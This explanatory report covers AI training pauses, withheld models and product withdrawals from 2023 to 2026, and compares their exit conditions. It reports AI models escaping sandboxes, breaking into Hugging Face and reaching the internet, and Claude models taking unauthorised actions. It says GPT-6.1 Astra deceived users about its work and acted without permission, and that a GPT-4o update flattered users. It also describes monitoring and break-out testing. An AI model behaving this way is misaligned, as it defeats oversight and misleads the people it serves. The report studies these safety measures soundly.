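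OpenAI's first proposed safety check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the company did not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass the check, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In its 30 November essay, the company also did not name an outside body to verify compliance.

The Rupture Brief reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's record of the measure but argued that the companies' figures are not comparable, because each company tests its models on its own private code. The same model would score better at a company with more repetitive code.

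Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results and can make it much more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities and o1 scores 142.5. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. OpenAI's proposal would partly address this by using other tests alongside perplexity, but the companies would have to agree on those tests too.

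Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in an interview published on 7 December that "we must establish a stopping point". Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies. This would provide the independent check that OpenAI's essays lacked. It also resembles the auditor arrangement that Felstead considered easier to defend in court than a direct agreement between rivals.

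## Pauses in AI training and release in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped certain kinds of training or held back particular models without waiting for a joint agreement. Both continued other AI development, and each decided for itself when to resume the paused work.

In June the US government also asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, giving some customers the model before others. The request left the decision to OpenAI, and a staggered launch does not interrupt training. By August both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some new models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

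### OpenAI's August pause

Two events led OpenAI to pause development in August, the first time it had done so for safety reasons, according to Fortune (2026). In July, models it was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI also found that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the July incident. Fortune reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development at that level until it had worked out further safeguards. The pause is therefore a rare example of a company acting on a commitment to pause, and OpenAI made the decision on preliminary evidence.

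On 7 August OpenAI announced that it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI gave details of the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

By then OpenAI had ended one part of the pause, a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. During those two weeks it tested its research systems for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no start date, as were many projects involving Astra or cybersecurity. Smaller training runs continued, as did the Astra projects that already met OpenAI's new security requirements.

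A waiting project could restart once OpenAI had moved it to an environment with stronger barriers between the model, the internet and the company's other systems. Engineers can check whether that has been done. For the largest run, OpenAI wanted to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended and respond to human oversight. It did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

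OpenAI drew up these requirements after it had begun stopping work, so projects resumed under a new condition that looks stricter than the old one. Judging projects one by one also let safer work restart early, as the graded rules for recombinant DNA did in the 1970s. But OpenAI alone decided which projects qualified, and it could loosen its rules during a pause as well as tighten them. It was preparing to rewrite the Preparedness Framework itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

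The safeguards that came out of the August pause include monitoring, which OpenAI estimated adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which would be a much smaller halt than the one in August.

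The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* warned that OpenAI's pause might not last under commercial pressure. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A launch within weeks does not prove that the company gave in to that pressure, because it had promised to slow down only until its safeguards were ready. But OpenAI judged them ready while its competitors were releasing their own models.

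OpenAI later announced that reinforcement learning on its frontier models had resumed on 1 October, but the news reports of that announcement do not mention the largest training run. OpenAI may have started that run then, postponed it again or replaced it with another.

### The September halt

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet. The company contained the incident and halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also stopped using them internally, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. KSL's report, an early version of a Reuters story, dates the incident to 2 September, which would make the halt about four weeks long.

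OpenAI still launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week after 20 September, while researchers could not train the next generation.

OpenAI used the halt to strengthen its defences, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and its developers have since released corrected versions. Frontier training has resumed, but without internet access.

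Attacking a system is a better test of its safety than finishing a policy document. The US government only had to finish a policy document to end its 2014 pause on gain-of-function research. But OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided that it had passed. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards. BNN Bloomberg reported that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

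The September incident also suggests that OpenAI let some of the work paused in August restart before its defences were ready. Isolation from the internet was one of the requirements the company had announced on 18 August, and a model got online a month later. OpenAI had only begun to put those requirements in place, so the incident doesn't show that the finished controls failed.

OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training 22 days earlier. Outsiders could not question the decision during that time, which was twice as long as the halt itself.

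### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, with training still halted, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due in October and was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was more deceptive about what it had and had not done, and it would continue a task without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI concluded that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

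OpenAI set no condition for lifting this halt. It did not promise to repair GPT-6.1 and release it later, and instead turned to making future models safer. The halt was permanent for GPT-6.1, but customers waited only about seven weeks after the announcement for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November. OpenAI had judged GPT-6.1 against its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.2 scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on honesty or on care about permission, that would mean OpenAI had relaxed its standard.

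Withholding a finished model is a bigger commercial sacrifice than postponing an experiment. It was easier here because GPT-6 Astra remained available, so nobody lost a product they were using. In *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, the software developer Reece (2026) expected some disappointment among people drawn to Anthropic's Opus 5.5 by its price and quality. He also guessed that OpenAI had timed the news to lower expectations before its developer conference the next day. The rivalry he describes could produce pushback, but his post is one person's prediction and not evidence of a campaign.

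### What Anthropic delayed

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training after its Claude models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped work on new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria.

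Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, rather than case-by-case decisions, and thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent incidents.

Anthropic's next delay was again its own case-by-case decision. In an essay published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November until January, a delay of six weeks or more (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, correctly described this as a delay in training, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest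 frontier model to address security*, wrote that the company had put off releasing its latest model.

The confusion probably arose because Amodei described two other delays in the same essay. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers, the software that detects misuse. It had also restricted its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson quoted both passages but treated all three delays as one.

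According to Amodei, Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, not because of any incident. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. During the delay, staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others.

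Anthropic will extend the delay unless it is satisfied with its progress by January. That is a substantive condition, but only Anthropic can tell whether it has met it. The company had dropped its fixed promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy in February, so no rule required this delay or determines when it ends. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. An outsider would need the company's original schedule to answer that. The staff transfers are better evidence of a real sacrifice, since researchers who work on security are not making the next model more capable.

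### A waiting period before AI improves AI

Amodei also proposed a legal limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more powerful model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait and may lengthen it over time. The Straits Times saw the difference between the proposed legal wait and the voluntary one as a sign of pressure from investors to keep releasing models. A legal wait would also apply to Anthropic's American competitors, so it would weaken the company's competitive position less than a voluntary wait of the same length.

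Research does not stop during the wait, because staff can go on using the previous model. Suppose that research with the old model runs at a fraction v of the speed it would reach with the new one. A wait of w days then costs

(1 − v) · w

days of progress. If v is 0.8, a 60-day wait costs 12 days and a 14-day wait costs fewer than three. If the new model would double the speed of research, v is 0.5 and the costs rise to 30 and seven days. The wait therefore slows research most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is when Amodei most wants a brake. He compared it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

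Critics calculated that the proposed wait would slow AI development only slightly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the proposal into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Even if all research stopped during each 14-day wait, six waits would add only 12 weeks. These figures depend on assumptions about self-improvement, because AI models can't yet build their successors without people. But both calculations suggest that Anthropic's voluntary wait would gain it weeks or a few months, less than the extra year or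 two that Amodei had argued in September could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), had already called for slowing, but not stopping, the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last claim.

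In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) disagreed with Amodei mainly about how much time safety research needs. He thought it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he favoured pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he thought the United States should resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Someone who expects the safety problems to be solved within a year or two has less reason to risk losing the lead and more reason to prefer Amodei's plan.

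Amodei also suggested that Congress could pass a law letting a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted. Johnson reported that he preferred blocking new models that lack adequate safeguards to limiting computing power for AI research, because a company whose models were blocked could end its own pause by making its technology safer. Anthropic has already given METR and two other outside organisations access to its models similar to what employees have. These organisations can tell the company that its safeguards are inadequate, but a federal body with legal powers could keep a pause in force when the company wanted to end it.

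### Whether pushback tested the pauses

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | July incident and possible critical cyber capabilities | A research model gained internet access | Poor results in two areas of safety | No incident; a higher safety standard |
| What stopped | Some reinforcement learning, the largest planned run and many Astra projects | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Release | Pretraining of the next model |
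| What continued | Smaller training runs and some Astra projects | Product launches | Work on later models | Sales of existing models |
| Exit condition | New security requirements; more evidence of alignment for the largest run | Stronger defences | None | Satisfactory progress by January |
| Who judges it | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Length | Two weeks for some training, longer for the rest | 11 days | Permanent for this model | At least six weeks |
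| When the public learned | 7 and 18 August | Restart disclosed on 23 October | 28 September | 30 November |

Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on 30 November, to $98.85, after the company announced its six-week delay. It had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had dipped below the offering price of $83 the week before the announcement. The rise is weak evidence against the idea that shareholders punish any delay. Nolan noted that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend, and these could also have moved the price. Investors may also have read the essay as a sign that management was in control, or they may have cared more about existing products than about a model whose training had not begun. Their reaction is also a poor guide to how they would treat a delay of six months.

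Much of the staff pressure was for more caution. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, told Axios in August that researchers were worried because the problem seemed older and more widespread than they had first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter asking for more coordination on the pace of development. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. American politics was also moving towards caution after a midterm election in which many voters had turned against AI and data centres.

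Critics of this kind want longer halts, so they do not add to the pressure to end them. Customers had little reason to campaign against the pauses, which stopped research or a launch but took away nothing that people already used. OpenAI's two-week halt in training was already over when the company told the public how long it had lasted. Rivals applied little visible pressure, partly because both companies were slowing some of their work in the same few months. Each pause was also short enough that the company could expect to remain near the front of the field.

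Anthropic's decision in January could be a harder test. If the company is dissatisfied with its safeguards, it will have to extend the delay while competitors train new models and shareholders see the schedule slip. If it starts on time, outsiders will have to judge whether the safeguards improved enough or the company accepted weaker ones than it wanted, based only on its own account and whatever the embedded evaluators may publish.

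## AI products and uses withdrawn from the public

Users complain the same day when a company withdraws an AI product they already rely on, unlike when it holds back an unreleased model. The company can also give in faster than a drug company or the owner of a power station, because it controls the computers that run its chatbot and restoring it may take little more than a change of settings.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

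OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it became the default model for most ChatGPT users. On 7 August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, found that losing GPT-4o was the biggest complaint in a Reddit discussion that OpenAI staff held about the launch.

Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reports that complaints quickly filled the discussion Sam Altman was hosting. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying customers got the model back, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* (2025) noted. At first they had to turn on a setting to find it, but OpenAI returned it to their ordinary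 menu the following week. Altman admitted that removing the older models so abruptly had been "a mistake", according to *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT*. He also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again, VentureBeat reported.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o to replace it with a model it considered better, not as a safety measure. The reaction is still relevant because users lose the same thing whatever the company's reason. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others valued its warmth or treated it as a companion. A company that withdrew such a model as dangerous would face complaints from the same people. ChatGPT's customers got GPT-4o back in about a day, compared with 18 months for patients who wanted alosetron back.

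An earlier withdrawal, which OpenAI did make partly for safety, met much less resistance. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed harmful ideas. Few people had had time to grow attached to the update, and users got the previous version back.

### Why the 2026 retirement held

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Customers had 15 days' notice this time, though whether that was "plenty" is debatable. OpenAI said it had restored the model in 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's style. It had since given GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and let users adjust traits such as warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

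The 0.1% figure makes the group look smaller than it was. OpenAI had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million in October 2025. If half of them used it on a given day, 0.1% would be 400,000 people. The 0.1% is also a share of all users, including free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, about 2% of those who could choose the model would have done so. OpenAI had helped shrink the group by making newer models the default. Still, far fewer people would lose the model than in August, when it disappeared for everyone.

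OpenAI's legal risk had grown in the meantime. Less than three weeks after GPT-4o came back, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. They alleged that the model had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits blamed GPT-4o for suicides and delusions and accused OpenAI of rushing it to market. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. It did not mention any of these cases in its retirement notice, but they made it riskier to give in to another protest, as the claims over rofecoxib did for Merck.

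*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that many users protested and some tried to build their own versions of the model. They could do this because OpenAI still sold GPT-4o to software developers through its programming interface (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). This access probably weakened the protest somewhat. In a halt meant to protect vulnerable people, it would also have been a serious gap, since the most attached users had the strongest reason to look for it. OpenAI did not reverse the retirement, and in March it also retired GPT-5.1, one of the two models it had offered as substitutes.

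### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Governments have usually given AI companies conditions to meet before a product can return, and Italy was the first to do so. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company suspended ChatGPT in Italy. The regulator also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages.

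In April the Garante set out its terms, with a date for each, in Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023).

| Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Publish a clear notice about its use of data |
| 30 April | Ask users to declare their age |
| 30 April | Name consent or "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for training on users' data |
| 30 April | Let people correct or erase false information about themselves, and object to the use of their data |
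| 15 May | Run an information campaign in the Italian media |
| 31 May | Submit a plan for verifying ages, to be working by 30 September |

OpenAI said it had met the April conditions, and ChatGPT returned on the 28th, Fortune (2023) reported. The halt had lasted four weeks. The terms worked well as an exit condition because they were specific and OpenAI could meet them quickly. But they left open the largest question, whether OpenAI had a valid legal basis for its training. OpenAI only had to name a basis, and the Garante reserved the right to judge it later. The terms due after ChatGPT's return were also harder to enforce, because the regulator had already given up its main means of pressure. The Garante later found that OpenAI had not carried out the information campaign.

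In December 2024, the Garante announced a €15 million fine at the end of its investigation. It had concluded that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The regulator also ordered a six-month media campaign.

A court in Rome annulled the Garante's decision to fine OpenAI on 18 March 2026 without considering whether the company had broken the law. Under European rules, a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it is based. OpenAI had no EU establishment when Italy imposed the block, so the Garante could act. But OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish regulator recognised it as the company's European establishment in February 2024. The judge held that the case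 should have moved to Ireland then (PPC Land, 2026). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts the fine as Europe's only one in this field.

The ruling did not affect the 2023 block, and national regulators can still order provisional measures in urgent cases. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the accusations will presumably pass to the Irish regulator. More than three years after ChatGPT returned to Italy, no court has decided whether its training was lawful.

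### The Grok blocks of January 2026

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into his social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found they could upload a photograph of a real person and have Grok undress them or put them in a sexual pose. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children.

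*Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) reported that Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia restricted it a day later, the first countries to do so. The Philippines followed on 16 January. Malaysia had already rejected two replies from X because they relied on users to report abuse and did not address the risks in the tool's design. According to Bernama, Malaysia promised to keep the restriction "until effective safeguards are implemented". That condition was substantive, but the three governments did little to test whether it had been met.

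The Philippines restored access to Grok after five days. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reports that the decision followed a technical assessment by several agencies. xAI had pledged to disable image manipulation that could produce deepfakes and to exclude pornography, but on the day the ban ended, Manila Bulletin (2026) reported that officials still expected to meet the company to settle the terms. Malaysia restored access after 12 days. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) attributes the decision to a meeting with X and the company's "initial confirmation" that the safeguards were in place.

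Indonesia, the most cautious of the countries that blocked Grok, lifted its block after about three weeks. It accepted a letter in which X promised technical safeguards, limits on some features and stricter enforcement. An official, Alexander Sabar, called this "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and threatened to block Grok again if X broke its promises, ANTARA reported.

Two days after Indonesia's announcement, Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) gave reason to doubt the safeguards. Nine reporters had asked Grok for sexualised images, and it sometimes made them even when told that the people shown did not consent. X had stopped Grok from posting such images publicly and had added further limits in places where they are illegal, according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The limits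 may have been tighter in the three Asian countries, so the test doesn't prove that X broke its word there, but it does show that X's assurance was weak evidence that the problem had gone away. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that still found explicit material on the platform.

Britain and the European Union left Grok available during their investigations, which have taken far longer. The British regulator, Ofcom, opened its case in January and moved to the decision stage in October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The EU's case, announced in the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), was also undecided in early December. In *Grok is a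 Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that X should have assessed Grok in its yearly risk reports, but none of the three reports mentions it. She also cites documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

A quick block led to promises within days but little proof. The slower investigations may produce proof, but the product has stayed on sale for almost a year in the meantime. A regulator could combine the two approaches by restoring a chatbot without its image tools and allowing those tools back only after independent testers have tried to misuse them.

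The EU has since banned the use itself. From 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems in the EU without adequate safeguards against making sexual images of people without their consent, or of children. Kitson gives abuse detection as an example in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). On the ban's second day, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still reachable, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Two days is too short a time to judge the ban, but many of these sites have less to lose in Europe than X does. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if regulators do not enforce the existing ones.

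### Amazon's moratorium on police facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of known faces. Amazon sold such a tool, Rekognition, to the police, and researchers and civil-liberties groups had criticised its errors for two years. In June 2020, as protests over the police killing of George Floyd spread across the United States, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use, hoping Congress would pass rules in that time. IBM left the general-purpose facial recognition business the same week, and Microsoft promised not to sell to American police until a federal law was in place.

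Congress passed no such law in that year, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice", although commercial pressure usually shortens such halts. Groups that search for missing children and trafficking victims could use Rekognition throughout. In January 2024 a government inventory revealed that the FBI was starting a project with the software. Amazon denied relaxing the moratorium, which it said covered police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations. Rekognition's other features remained available.

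### Two bans loosened in 2022

New Orleans banned police facial recognition in December 2020. Virginia's legislature voted unanimously to bar local and campus police from using it, starting in July 2021, unless a later statute allowed it. Both relaxed their bans within two years. In July 2022 the New Orleans council let police request searches when investigating violent crimes. A Virginia law permitting the technology for a list of purposes took effect the same month.

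Supporters of loosening the bans mainly cited crime. Murders in the United States had risen by almost 30% in 2020, and in 2022 New Orleans had one of the highest murder rates of any large American city and too few police officers. Supporters argued that a match could give detectives a lead when no witness would talk, and that officers would treat it only as a lead. Research by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, published in 2024, linked police use of facial recognition in American cities to lower homicide rates, but cities that buy the technology may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure.

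Opponents replied that the software makes mistakes and that Black people suffer most from them. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, found that many systems produced 10 to 100 times more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. In November 2022 police in Georgia jailed Randal Reid, a Black man who had never been to Louisiana, for almost a week because a facial recognition match had linked him to thefts near New Orleans. Opponents also feared that a tool for solving murders would become a way to follow people around the city.

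Virginia's new law answered some of these objections. Police may not use a match to justify a warrant or track people live in public places. The software must find the right person at least 98% of the time in a NIST test and perform about equally well for different groups. But the 98% figure doesn't limit false matches. If a system wrongly matches two strangers with probability f, a search of N photographs produces on average

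N · f

wrong people. With f at one in 100,000 and two million photographs, that is 20, however reliably the system finds the right person when he is in the database. The rule against using a match to get a warrant therefore protects suspects more than the accuracy standard does.

New Orleans shows how use of a technology can expand after a ban is partly lifted. In the first year, almost all the searches concerned Black people and most failed to identify a suspect, according to police records that Politico obtained. In May 2025 the *Washington Post* revealed that for two years officers had received live alerts, which the 2022 ordinance did not allow, from a private network of more than 200 cameras that scanned passers-by for wanted people. The police chief had suspended the alerts a month earlier. By then the emergency had eased, as killings in the city had more than halved between 2022 and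 2024, but the council had not restored the ban.

Some older bans on police use of facial recognition lasted longer, but officers sometimes got around them. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco, whose ban dates from 2019, and in Austin, Texas, sometimes asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. City and state limits on local police don't cover federal agents, and since 2025 immigration officers have scanned people's faces in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. EU law has prohibited live facial recognition by police in public places since February 2025, with exceptions for serious crimes and missing people. But the British government announced in January 2026 that it would increase the number of police vans with live facial recognition cameras from 10 to 50.

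### Length, exit conditions and remaining limits

| | Length | Exit condition | Limits that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | About a day | None | Paying users only |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Permanent | None | Gone from ChatGPT, but open to developers |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Four weeks | Dated list of tasks | New notices, age declaration and rights to object |
| Grok in the Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia, 2026 | 5, 12 and about 22 days | Safeguards, largely on the company's word | X's pledges, with official monitoring |
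| Amazon's police moratorium | Since June 2020; Amazon last confirmed it in January 2024 | One year at first, then none | Police departments may not compare faces in criminal investigations |
| New Orleans ban | 19 months | None | Violent crimes only |
| Virginia ban | One year | A new statute | Accuracy standard; no live tracking; no warrants based on a match |

Amazon's voluntary moratorium outlasted the public bans in New Orleans and Virginia, although the company could have ended it without anyone's permission. It probably lasted because it deprived the police of very little. Few forces are known to have used Rekognition, and the others could buy from specialists such as Clearview AI, so Amazon gave up a small market and met hardly any pushback. The two bans applied to every supplier, so they did more to stop police use of facial recognition, but they also gave the police and their supporters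 a much stronger reason to fight them.

Virginia's exit condition added almost nothing, because a legislature can always pass a new statute. It made the change easy to present as the next step in a plan. The law could have required more, such as a published audit of errors before any vote. Italy's list shows that a regulator can write concrete terms in less than two weeks. Its weakness was that OpenAI regained its Italian customers before the hardest tasks were due.
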